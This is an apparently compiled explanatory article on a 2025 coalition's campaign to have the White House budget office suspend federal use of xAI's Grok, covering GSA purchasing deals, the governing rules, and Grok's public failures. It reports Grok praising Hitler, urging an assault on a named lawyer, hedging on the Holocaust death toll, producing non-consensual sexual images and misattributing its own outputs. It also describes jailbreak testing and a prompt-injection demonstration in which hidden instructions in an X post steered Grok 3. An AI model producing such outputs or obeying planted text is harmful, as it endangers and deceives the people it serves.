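# The 2025 demand that the White House budget office suspend federal use of xAI's Grok

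## How Grok came to be offered to federal agencies

On August 28, 2025, a coalition of 32 advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to bar every US federal agency from buying or using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In their letter, Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, the groups cited Grok's antisemitic and extremist outputs and President Trump's five-week-old order against ideologically biased AI in government. Four weeks later, the government's purchasing agency offered Grok to every agency for 42 cents.

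Grok is a family of large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to users. Musk launched xAI in 2023 and released Grok that November. PolitiFact describes it as an alternative to chatbots Musk views as left-leaning. On X, Musk's social network, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok often replies publicly in under 450 characters. xAI sells the same family of models to businesses and governments.

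Public Citizen, which led the coalition, is a consumer-advocacy organisation that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. Besides objecting to Grok, the coalition argues in its letter that the government should trust no large language model until Congress has passed strong regulation. Axios (2025), which obtained the letter first, noted that most of the signatories oppose many of Trump's policies and were using one of those policies to keep Grok out of the federal government.

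### Who controls what

The groups wrote to Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), because OMB, part of the Executive Office of the President, issues memoranda that tell agencies how they must buy and use AI. An instruction from OMB could stop all agencies from using Grok at once. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, and says it oversees more than $110 billion in products and services this way. GSA can make a product available to agencies or withdraw it, but its price agreements do not require any agency to buy.

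Whether the government had "approved" Grok in 2025 depends on what one means by approval, since federal buying involves several separate steps.

A schedule listing puts a product in GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose terms GSA has already negotiated. Many technology companies sell there through a reseller, and xAI used Carahsoft, a large distributor of software to governments. GSA describes a listing as a trusted path into the federal market.

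A OneGov deal adds a government-wide price. GSA launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025 to bargain directly with manufacturers on behalf of the whole government. Before that, agencies had often paid different prices for identical software. Buyers can still choose other products and must follow the normal ordering rules, including obtaining quotes, according to the programme's website, *OneGov IT*.

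FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, separately checks whether a cloud service protects government data well enough, and the Pentagon grades services by "Impact Levels" according to how sensitive the data are. Neither process tests a chatbot's answers for bias, so a model could pass both and still produce praise of Hitler.

Use begins only when an agency orders a tool and gives its staff access. A GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders under all the OneGov AI offers, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. That total counts people with access to any company's product, whether or not they used it, and there is no separate count for Grok.

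### From DOGE to the Pentagon

The first reports of Grok inside the government concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Musk led in the first months of Trump's second term, and did not involve a GSA deal. A May 2025 Reuters story, available from InnovationAus as *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*, relied on three unnamed people. One said that DOGE was using a customised Grok to analyse government data and prepare reports. The other two said that DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok, although the department had not approved it.

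A department spokesperson denied this, saying that DOGE "hasn't pushed any employees to use any particular tools or products". Reuters could not determine which data DOGE had fed into Grok, whether Homeland Security staff had followed the alleged instruction, or what the government would have paid. A letter from members of Congress, published on Rep. Beyer's website, cites a separate report that a DOGE staffer who also worked for Musk's rocket company SpaceX had built an assistant on Grok-2 and hosted it on a personal website. The letter repeats press coverage on this point and does not independently confirm it.

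Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Reuters that Musk could have violated a criminal conflict-of-interest law if he took part in decisions to use Grok. If DOGE staff promoted it on their own initiative, perhaps to please him, that would be an ethical problem in Painter's view, but not a violation of the statute. The Reuters story contains no evidence that Musk took part.

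The ordinary purchasing route opened in June. One anonymous source in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* said that GSA employees met xAI representatives, without Musk, on June 4. FedScoop also found an xAI service agreement on Carahsoft's website with a file marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". The document is better evidence than the source's recollection, and it suggests that GSA had accepted xAI's terms of service by late June.

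GSA was meanwhile preparing to try the model. In July, FedScoop's *Grok for gov?* described a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub where GSA staff discussed adding Grok 3 to a testing platform and one employee apparently struggled to get access to it. That same week, Grok posted antisemitic statements on X. The GitHub page disappeared after FedScoop published its story.

The posts and the publicity did not delay the next announcement. On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI "agents", systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for national security work. The department may spend far less than that limit. The office made the awards under its own purchasing authority. FedScoop's *Elon Musk’s Grok is now working with the US government* reported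 that OpenAI had received its contract on June 17. The other three companies joined in July. All four awards had the same limit, so the size of xAI's does not suggest special treatment. The release does not date the decision to include xAI, so it is unclear from the release whether officials had considered the previous week's posts.

xAI used the same day to launch "Grok for Government", a set of products for public customers. The announcement, which now carries the name "xAI for Government" on the company's site, promised custom models for national security and engineers with security clearances. xAI (2025) also stated that its products were available on the GSA schedule, and so to every federal department, agency or office.

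### A deal dropped and revived

By August xAI had fallen behind its competitors. GSA added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its schedule early in the month, then announced OneGov deals with OpenAI and Anthropic but nothing with xAI. Carahsoft's website had earlier shown a federal listing for xAI, but now showed only an xAI offer for state and local governments.

Wired reported in mid-August that GSA had planned a partnership with xAI like those with its competitors, but abandoned it after Grok's July posts. The report drew on emails between GSA and AI developers, according to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract*, and on unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. According to FedScoop, two sources said they *believed* the posts were the reason, which is more tentative than many retellings.

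GSA gave no official reason. Its spokesperson told FedScoop that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination" and that the agency was treating all companies equally. The archived Carahsoft page supports the claim that xAI had a federal listing and lost it, but does not show why. The posts are a plausible cause, and another possible cause is that Musk and Trump had fallen out that summer. The timing also counts slightly against a simple link to the posts, because xAI was advertising its GSA listing on July 14, several days after the worst of them, so GSA did not remove it at once.

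Wired's second report, at the end of August, quoted an email in which Josh Gruenbaum, commissioner of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, told colleagues that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* reproduces the message, which also asked for all the products "we had previously (3 & 4)", apparently Grok 3 and Grok 4. Gruenbaum also wanted someone to contact Carahsoft immediately.

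Whether or not it was leaked, the email is the strongest single piece of evidence about this period. The words "back" and "previously" confirm from inside GSA that xAI had been on the schedule and had come off it. "Per the WH" is weaker evidence because it is one official's shorthand for a White House wish, with no name or reason given. The request was also narrower than some coverage suggested. Futurism wrote that the White House had ordered GSA to deploy Grok across the federal workforce, but the words it quoted concern a catalogue listing, which leaves each agency to decide whether to use Grok.

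If Gruenbaum's phrase was accurate, the coalition was asking one White House office to ban a product that someone else in the White House had just told GSA to restore.

### Forty-two cents

GSA announced its OneGov deal with xAI on September 25, 2025. A GSA official said the agency's safety team had already tested Grok, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. An agency pays $0.42 in total, no matter how many of its employees use Grok. The offer covers Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, and runs for 18 months, to March 2027. xAI also promised training and a team of engineers to help agencies build Grok into their work.

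GSA wrote that agencies would have an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with two sets of security standards, FedRAMP and the Pentagon's Impact Levels, with more features and higher usage limits. Presumably the 42-cent subscription did not itself meet those standards. "Aligned" is also a weaker term than "authorised", which describes a service that has completed the FedRAMP process.

The price was partly a joke. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Musk chose 42 as a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the comic novel in which it is the answer to the ultimate question of life. But it was also in line with the market. GSA's catalogue, as it stood in August 2026, gave these terms for the main chatbot offers:

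| Seller and product | Promotional price | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for one year | September 30, 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 per user | September 30, 2026 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency for one year | September 30, 2026 |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 31, 2027 |
| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | March 14, 2027 |

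The Anthropic entry is odd. GSA's original announcement gave a nominal fee of $1 for access across all three branches of government, and FedScoop understood this as $1 per agency per year. xAI's price was not unusual on either reading, but GSA called its 18-month term the longest of any OneGov AI agreement to that date.

These sums are far below normal prices. A Carahsoft purchase guide lists Grok at $360 per user per year, so 42 cents would not cover one user for a day. At the listed price, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $5.4 million over 18 months. The true saving is smaller, because few agencies would buy a seat for everyone at full price.

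Companies accept such prices because they expect to benefit later. Washington Technology's *GSA's OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025) compared the offers to loss leaders, goods sold below cost to bring in other orders. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, as reported by FedScoop, thinks the main effect is on employees' habits. Once they have built months of work around one chatbot, she argues, moving them is expensive even if a rival's licence is cheap, so the agency has lost much of its bargaining power by the time the discount ends. Federal purchasing rules warn against below-cost entry prices for this reason. Companies may also have had a quicker reward, as FedScoop reported in August 2025 that GSA was considering faster FedRAMP reviews for those that joined the programme.

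GSA denies that the deals lock agencies in. It argues that agencies can still choose among products and that having several cheap offers encourages competition. It told Fortune that it kept the deals short to prevent any one model from dominating. Outsiders have had trouble checking the terms. The Washington Technology columnist had requested copies of some OneGov agreements under the Freedom of Information Act and had received no answer.

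OpenAI's offer gives some idea of what follows a trial price. GSA negotiated a 27-month agreement, starting October 1, 2026, under which agencies pay for ChatGPT according to use, at half the normal rate. GSA explained that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. Grok's 42-cent price lasts more than five months longer than OpenAI's $1 offer. During those months, an agency pays for each use of ChatGPT and almost nothing for Grok.

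## What Grok said, and what the incidents show

The coalition objected to Grok's output, not its price. Its August letter (Public Citizen, 2025) listed the episodes behind the objection, several of which were public posts on X between May and July 2025. One item, on Grok's repetition of climate-denial talking points, also includes clean-air accusations about xAI's gas turbines in Memphis, which are unrelated to the chatbot's answers.

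### May 2025

On May 14, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got a reply that never mentioned baseball. The reply called the genocide claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had rejected it. The coalition described the replies as accusations that South Africans were committing genocide, which is stronger than the text Czopek quotes. Grok was wrong to raise the subject at all and to present a claim without evidence as an open debate.

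xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any user's message. Someone changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company's statement in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within hours. xAI promised that employees could no longer alter the prompt without review, and it began publishing its prompts on GitHub.

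In the same week, Grok told a user that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because numbers can be manipulated for political ends. It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. According to headlines in Czopek's source list, Grok later blamed a "programming error". That is weak evidence, because a chatbot generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text and cannot inspect the company's code. The prompt is another possible cause. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reported that instructions xAI published on May 16 told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. If those instructions were already in force, applying them to the Holocaust would produce roughly what Grok wrote.

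### How the July posts came about

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with this, Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why, it wrote approvingly of rounding people up and of camps. Grok also advised users on how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a lawyer with a large following on X, and assault him. Stancil told Saeedy that there were hundreds of such posts.

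xAI explained the failure on July 12 in a statement that the website *Groks instructies* reproduces in full. When someone tags Grok on X, software prepares the request and attaches instructions before the language model writes a reply. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated that software, and the update brought back a set of discarded instructions.

The company's engineers looked for the harmful instructions by running ablations, removing parts of the instructions and watching how the replies changed. They blamed three lines, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

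With these lines in place, Grok matched hateful posts earlier in a thread, including antisemitic ones, and according to xAI it put this ahead of refusing. Its own replies presumably became part of the thread it read for the next request, so the hostility could build.

xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, a little over 16 hours after the update. It deleted the added instructions, rewrote the surrounding code and simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies. It also added monitoring and further checks before release. The company maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying model and that no other Grok service had suffered from it.

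On July 9, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This explanation fits the Stancil posts and the question about Hitler, where users were plainly trying to elicit inflammatory answers. It fits less well with an exchange described in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. A user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, and Grok, unprompted, used the phrase "every damn time", a reference to an antisemitic meme, about the surname Steinberg.

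The July 7 update also cannot have caused Grok's posts from the weekend before, which repeated stereotypes about Jewish executives in Hollywood. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* places those replies before 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on July 6, more than a day before the update. At 7:01, xAI published new prompts telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

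Willison at first guessed that these published lines had caused the Hitler posts. Someone at xAI may have suspected the same, because the company removed the line about political incorrectness on the night of July 8, according to GitHub logs that Saeedy cites. But xAI eventually blamed different lines, and Willison could not find one of them, the sentence about offending people, anywhere in the history of its published prompts. Anyone who had relied on the company's May promise of openness would therefore have been reading the wrong instructions.

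Musk gave a further reason to doubt that the prompt was the only cause. On July 12, the day of xAI's statement, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to use the system prompt to steer Grok between "woke" answers and MechaHitler, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". His account and xAI's can both be true if the old instructions brought out behavior the model had learned in training. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that xAI's safeguards must have been looser than other companies', because a small change of prompt does not push their models into Nazism, but the quoted comment includes no test of those models.

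Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9 and GSA later offered to agencies, had related faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the MechaHitler meme and answered with that. When they asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's views first. Willison (2025) reported that xAI acknowledged both problems and changed the prompts again. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that Grok 4's instructions had also allowed it to be politically incorrect, a permission xAI had just removed from Grok 3's. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI seemed to have dropped that permission in the mid-July edit.

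### The missing safety tests

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which AI companies usually describe how they tested a new model. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", Fortune (2025) reported. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint and, in Futurism's account, named even China's DeepSeek among the laboratories that customarily publish such documents. Both men work for competitors, and Google had itself taken months to publish a safety report on one of its models. But anyone could check whether the card existed, and Willison, who works for neither company, had noticed its absence too.

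The coalition's complaint about "the lack of any publicly available safety information" was already out of date when it sent its letter. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, eight days before the letter. xAI had tested whether Grok 4 answered harmful requests, carried out malicious tasks, or could be hijacked by planted text. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), that later model answered 5 to 7 per cent of requests that violated the company's safety policy, but only 0 to 2 per cent when the requests came with a jailbreak, a trick meant to defeat the refusal. It is odd that jailbreaks worked less well than plain requests; perhaps the model recognises an obvious attack more easily than a borderline question.

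Refusal tests are useful for a different problem. They count how often a model answers forbidden requests, but Grok made its remark about the name Steinberg after being asked to identify someone in a picture. xAI also set a low bar for honesty. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's rule for releasing a model, which requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

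xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has published more documentation. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on child safety and "epistemic bias", and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) followed in August. xAI still fell from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade, in the mid-2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first with a C+.

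The coalition also called Grok 4 "easy to jailbreak", citing a CyberScoop article on tests by the security firm SplxAI. The article's headline warns against "skipping security prompting", so the finding seems to concern the model without the protective instructions a careful customer would add. An earlier demonstration may matter more to an agency whose chatbot can search X. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer posted hidden instructions on X together with a rare keyword. According to Willison, whenever a user typed the keyword, Grok 3 found the post in its search and followed the instructions.

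### Neo-Nazi citations and sexualised images

In November 2025 Public Citizen published what it described as evidence that Grok cited neo-Nazi websites as credible sources. Decrypt's *Group Asks Federal Agency to Halt Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* reports that the evidence came from a Cornell University study of Grokipedia, the AI-powered encyclopedia Musk had launched in October. The study found that Grokipedia repeatedly cited extremist sites, including Stormfront. That is a reason to distrust xAI's choice of sources, but the study examined an encyclopedia and did not measure what the Grok chatbot would tell a federal employee.

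From late December 2025, users on X asked Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and it complied. In Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), the coalition wrote that Grok had reportedly made about one non-consensual sexual image per minute on December 28. The linked Washington Post passage is vaguer about the date. In it, the detection company Copyleaks estimated that rate for "one point last week".

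A New York Times estimate was far higher, at 1.8 million sexualised images of women within days, or 125 a minute if spread over ten days. The definitions differ, and "sexualised" may include much that Copyleaks left out. Even so, this is the coalition's best evidence of frequency, because Grok was producing such images routinely. Its relevance to agencies is less clear, since an office that uses Grok to draft and summarise text may not have the image tool. The Grok 4.1 card, published six weeks earlier, listed child sexual abuse material among the subjects of xAI's filters, but those filters may not have covered image editing on X.

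### Grok against other models

Incidents become famous because they are shocking, so they are a poor basis for comparing companies. Between August and October 2025, after xAI's July repairs, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, systematically compared six models in more than 25,000 chats using anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist material. According to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), its testers behaved like ordinary users, asking survey and open-ended questions, holding longer conversations, and submitting documents and images. Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism* (2026) reported that Claude came first with 80 out of 100, ChatGPT second with 57 and Grok last with 21.

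Grok's score of 21 depends partly on how it responded to harmful material. Outside the survey questions, a model earned top marks by telling the user that the material was harmful and explaining why. Some tasks asked for talking points in favour of a hateful document, so a model that merely obeyed would score badly even if it never volunteered an antisemitic remark. Digitpatrox's headline, *Grok is the most antisemitic chatbot according to the ADL*, therefore overstates the result. Grok did well at recognising anti-Jewish statements when asked about them directly in survey questions. Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism* reports that it scored zero on five of the 15 combinations of task and subject.

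Other Jewish groups, and some of ADL's own staff, have criticised its definitions. One of its anti-Zionist test statements is that Israel is an illegal creation of the United Nations, which many people would class as a political opinion. But Grok scored below 35 in all three categories, so it would still score poorly if the disputed one were left out. The document tasks are probably the most relevant to a government office, and Grok failed them badly.

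A smaller ADL study in March 2026 found that Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all rejected antisemitic ideas less reliably in Persian than in English, The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* reported. The study covered 800 responses to eight prompts, many of them about the war with Iran. Grok's sources included a Star Trek fan account on X.

None of this gives a failure rate for July 8, and xAI published no count in its statement. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, allows a rough estimate of the total number of replies. It counted 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that Grok answered about 62 per cent of requests over three months. At that rate, Grok would write more than 400,000 replies in 16 hours, and if a thousand were hateful, they would make up about one in 400. Traffic in July may well have been lower, because xAI opened the bot to all X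 users only in August. Half of the replies in the study had 20 or fewer views after two days, so few people see much of what Grok writes on X unless somebody circulates it.

### From the X bot to a government version

The July posts are weaker evidence of how a government chatbot would behave than they first appear, because the X bot had its own instructions. xAI publishes separate prompts for the bot and for its ordinary chat assistant. An agency's version would not have to read hostile threads or imitate their tone. FedScoop reported that GSA later tried to reproduce the failures in Grok 3 and Grok 4 before offering the product.

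The concern about xAI's control over Grok's instructions is harder to dismiss. Between February and July 2025, those instructions changed three times in ways that xAI later disowned. In the first case, an employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation, and xAI reversed the change after users noticed it. The other two cases were the May and July failures. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

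xAI also used this power on purpose. The New York Times put political questions to successive versions and found that by July 11 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. On abortion and discrimination Grok still leaned left, so the prompt had limits as a political instrument.

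xAI keeps some of this control even when customers write their own instructions. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company adds a fixed opening text when Grok 4 Fast, one of the two models in GSA's deal, runs through its programming interface. The text restates xAI's safety policy, which is a sensible precaution. But an agency that had tested the model would need to know whether xAI could change the text afterwards, and whether the agency would be told.

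## The three letters and the rules they invoke

Much of Grok's record was already public when the coalition first wrote to Vought. Its letters add the legal argument that the administration's own rules already excluded Grok, a claim anyone can check against those rules.

### From a ban to a suspension

Public Citizen organised the August 28 letter with the racial-justice group Color of Change, according to its press release, *New Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation*. The 32 signatories included the Consumer Federation of America, Common Cause, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Memphis Community Against Pollution, a group from the city where xAI runs its gas turbines. Axios noted that most of the signatories oppose many of Trump's policies. This gave them an incentive to find a prohibition in Trump's order, which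 is a reason to read the order closely, but it does not make their case wrong, since the rules bind agencies no matter who complains.

In August they asked OMB to "explicitly prohibit Grok's use within the federal government" and to stop any purchase or deployment immediately. GSA had not yet announced its deal with xAI, and OMB was still preparing its guidance on Trump's order.

The second letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), came a month after the OneGov deal. Twenty-five groups signed it on October 29, including 21 that had signed the August letter. They now asked OMB to suspend Grok's deployment under the deal until someone had completed a full compliance determination. They also wanted OMB to state publicly whether anyone had evaluated Grok against Trump's order, to require that safety tests and risk assessments be published as a condition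 of keeping the contract, and to explain to Congress and the public how the deal fitted the administration's rules. They sent copies to the congressional oversight committees and to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

Thirty groups signed the third letter on February 2, 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children on X. Public Citizen and its co-signers repeated the request for a suspension. They also demanded a formal investigation of Grok's failures and of the procurement process that had let it through, and an explanation of the legal basis for keeping Grok available. Nineteen groups signed all three letters. The new signers included the teachers' union AFT and the National Association of Voice Actors.

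A suspension is easier to defend than a ban, which would require the coalition to show that Grok breaks the rules. For a suspension, the coalition needs only serious doubts and the absence of any proof that Grok complies. In the legal essay *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch, Public Citizen's advocate on large technology companies, argues that suspension is routine risk management, that it presupposes no wrongdoing, and that agencies can reverse it.

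The coalition did not consistently hold this milder position, however. In the February letter, it wrote that the rules, taken together, support the "complete removal" of Grok from the OneGov deal, but on the next page it asked for a suspension. It had therefore stated a conclusion before the review it wanted had taken place.

In the August letter, Public Citizen also miscited Trump's order throughout as Executive Order 14099, which is the number of President Biden's *Moving Beyond COVID–19 Vaccination Requirements for Federal Workers* (2023). The letter gave the correct title and date, so readers could still identify the order. The coalition used the correct number, 14319, from October onward.

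### The argument in outline

The letters mix legal claims with examples and appeals to public trust. Without the rhetoric, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.
2. Agencies must stop using any AI system whose risks they cannot adequately reduce.
3. Grok's record shows that it is neither truthful nor neutral, and that xAI cannot reliably control it.
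4. The rules require a published evaluation of Grok, and there is none.
5. OMB must therefore take Grok out of federal use, at least until a review clears it.

The previous section dealt with most of the evidence about Grok's behaviour. The claims about the rules are where the argument is most exposed.

### Which AI an agency must stop using

The coalition's second claim rests on a sentence in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which OMB issued in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. OMB wrote that if proper risk mitigation is not possible, "agencies must cease the use of the AI". On its own, that sentence seems to cover everything from a benefits algorithm to a chatbot that drafts emails.

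In context, the sentence about ceasing use is narrower. The paragraph begins with an instruction to manage the risks of AI that could have significant impacts, which OMB calls "high-impact AI". The next sentence covers what agencies should do when "the high-impact AI" performs badly. The sentence about ceasing use follows directly, so "the AI" most naturally means the high-impact AI just mentioned. The appendix removes most of the remaining doubt. There OMB limits its detailed risk-management requirements to high-impact uses and tells agencies to discontinue any that do not meet them. Even Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, described the required review as one for "high-impact" AI.

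Under the memorandum, an agency judges each use of a product rather than classifying the product once. *Memo 25-21* (2025), AGORA's plain-text copy, contains the full definition. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, deciding who receives benefits, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals seeking to enter the country, and hiring or dismissing federal staff.

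The rule therefore doesn't cover an official who asks Grok to shorten a press release, but it probably covers one who asks it to rank job applicants and mostly follows the ranking, even if a human signs the final decision. The duty could force one office to stop using Grok while another continued. To justify a government-wide suspension, the coalition would need to show that agencies were using Grok for high-impact work and that no safeguards could make that work acceptable. None of the three letters identifies a specific use of Grok by an agency.

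Two weeks after the third letter, Branch came closer to showing a violation. He reported that the Energy Department was piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which handles nuclear weapons safety, to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents. The department's inventory listed its testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". An agency must complete the impact assessment before deploying AI for a high-impact use. But OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and drafting becomes high-impact only when somebody bases an important decision on the draft. The example is therefore troubling but not a clear violation.

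Agencies also had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document the safeguards for high-impact uses. The coalition sent its last letter two months before that deadline.

Grok's record would still matter in a high-impact review. OMB's list of sources of risk includes misleading outputs, outputs that discriminate against protected groups, and deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and Grok's history includes examples of all three. The image episode is harder to match to OMB's wording. In February the coalition paraphrased the duty as covering "foreseeable risks of severe harm", which describes the images well, but that phrase does not appear in OMB's sentence. An agency would have to ask whether the failure on X affected its own use of Grok.

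### Whether GSA had to publish an evaluation

In October the coalition wrote that GSA must, at the very least, publish a determination of its assessment of Grok under M-25-21. In that memorandum, a determination is an agency's written decision that a particular use is not high-impact, even though it falls into a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact. An agency may also waive some of the safeguards. It must publish a summary of each determination and waiver, or state that it has none.

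Neither document is an evaluation of a product, and GSA does not produce either one when it negotiates a price for other agencies. If GSA's own staff used Grok for high-impact work, GSA would have the same duties as any other user.

The coalition has a stronger case under the companion memorandum on purchasing, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025). It covers AI acquired "by or on behalf of" agencies, a phrase that could cover purchases by a central buyer such as GSA. Agencies must, to the greatest extent practicable, test products before awarding a contract. Their contracts must let them keep testing afterwards, and any independent evaluation should use data that the company has not seen.

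Even so, OMB did not require agencies to publish the results. It required only that contracts not prevent an agency from disclosing them *internally*. The coalition's August claim that the lack of public safety information "categorically disqualified" Grok is weak for the same reason. OMB encourages agencies to obtain documentation from companies, which can provide it privately. OMB could have made publication a condition for Grok, as the coalition asked, but the April memoranda did not require it to.

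The dates also pose a problem for the coalition. M-25-22 applies to contracts whose solicitations were issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after April 3. GSA announced the Grok deal on September 25, so the memorandum is hard to apply to the deal itself. It might well have covered a Grok order from an agency that requested quotes in November, or any later extension of the deal. The passage the coalition quoted in August, about ensuring that agencies' use of purchased AI "will conform" to M-25-21, comes from an instruction to update internal procedures by December 29.

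Two provisions of M-25-22 could help with xAI's habit of changing Grok's instructions. Agencies should consider requiring companies to notify them before adding new features or components, which could arguably include a revised system prompt. OMB also encourages contracts that require a company to return to an earlier version if a new one performs worse. The coalition never asked for such terms, although they would have addressed the problem more directly than another round of test results, which might be out of date after the next change.

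### What Trump's order forbids

Of the rules the letters invoke, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies most closely to Grok's behaviour. Trump signed it on July 23, 2025. Under section 3, agency heads may buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle applies regardless of the developer's intentions, so Grok's doubts about the Holocaust death toll and its off-topic answer about South Africa violate it whether they came from a programming error, a badly worded prompt or something else. The Hitler posts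 violate it less clearly, because someone who asks which historical figure would best deal with an enemy is hardly looking for factual information.

Intent does matter for neutrality, because developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. xAI attributed the July posts to old instructions that an update had brought back by mistake. If that is true, the company did not intend those outputs, and this rule does not cover them. The May incident is a closer case. Somebody at xAI presumably meant to change Grok's answers on South Africa, but it is unclear whether an employee acting without permission counts as "the developer."

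The coalition could reply by citing the sentence just before it, which requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. That sentence contains no reference to intention. The order leaves open whether it sets a separate standard for outputs or is explained by the sentence that follows.

There is stronger evidence of deliberate slant than the incidents in the letters. xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and the New York Times found that prompt updates had moved many of its answers to the right. But xAI published that instruction, and Trump directed OMB to let companies comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing system prompts or similar documents. A company can apparently sell a slanted model if it discloses the slant to buyers. Disclosure is a much weaker defence for the July instruction not to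 be afraid to offend people, which was apparently missing from xAI's published prompts.

In its August letter, the coalition also cut off the order's phrase "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) after "dogmas". This does not change the legal meaning much, because "such as" makes DEI only an example, but it hides what Trump was targeting. In the order's opening section, Trump complains of a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers in pictures, another that would not celebrate the achievements of white people, and a third that objected to "misgendering" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. An official who read the order with those examples in mind would not have thought first of Grok.

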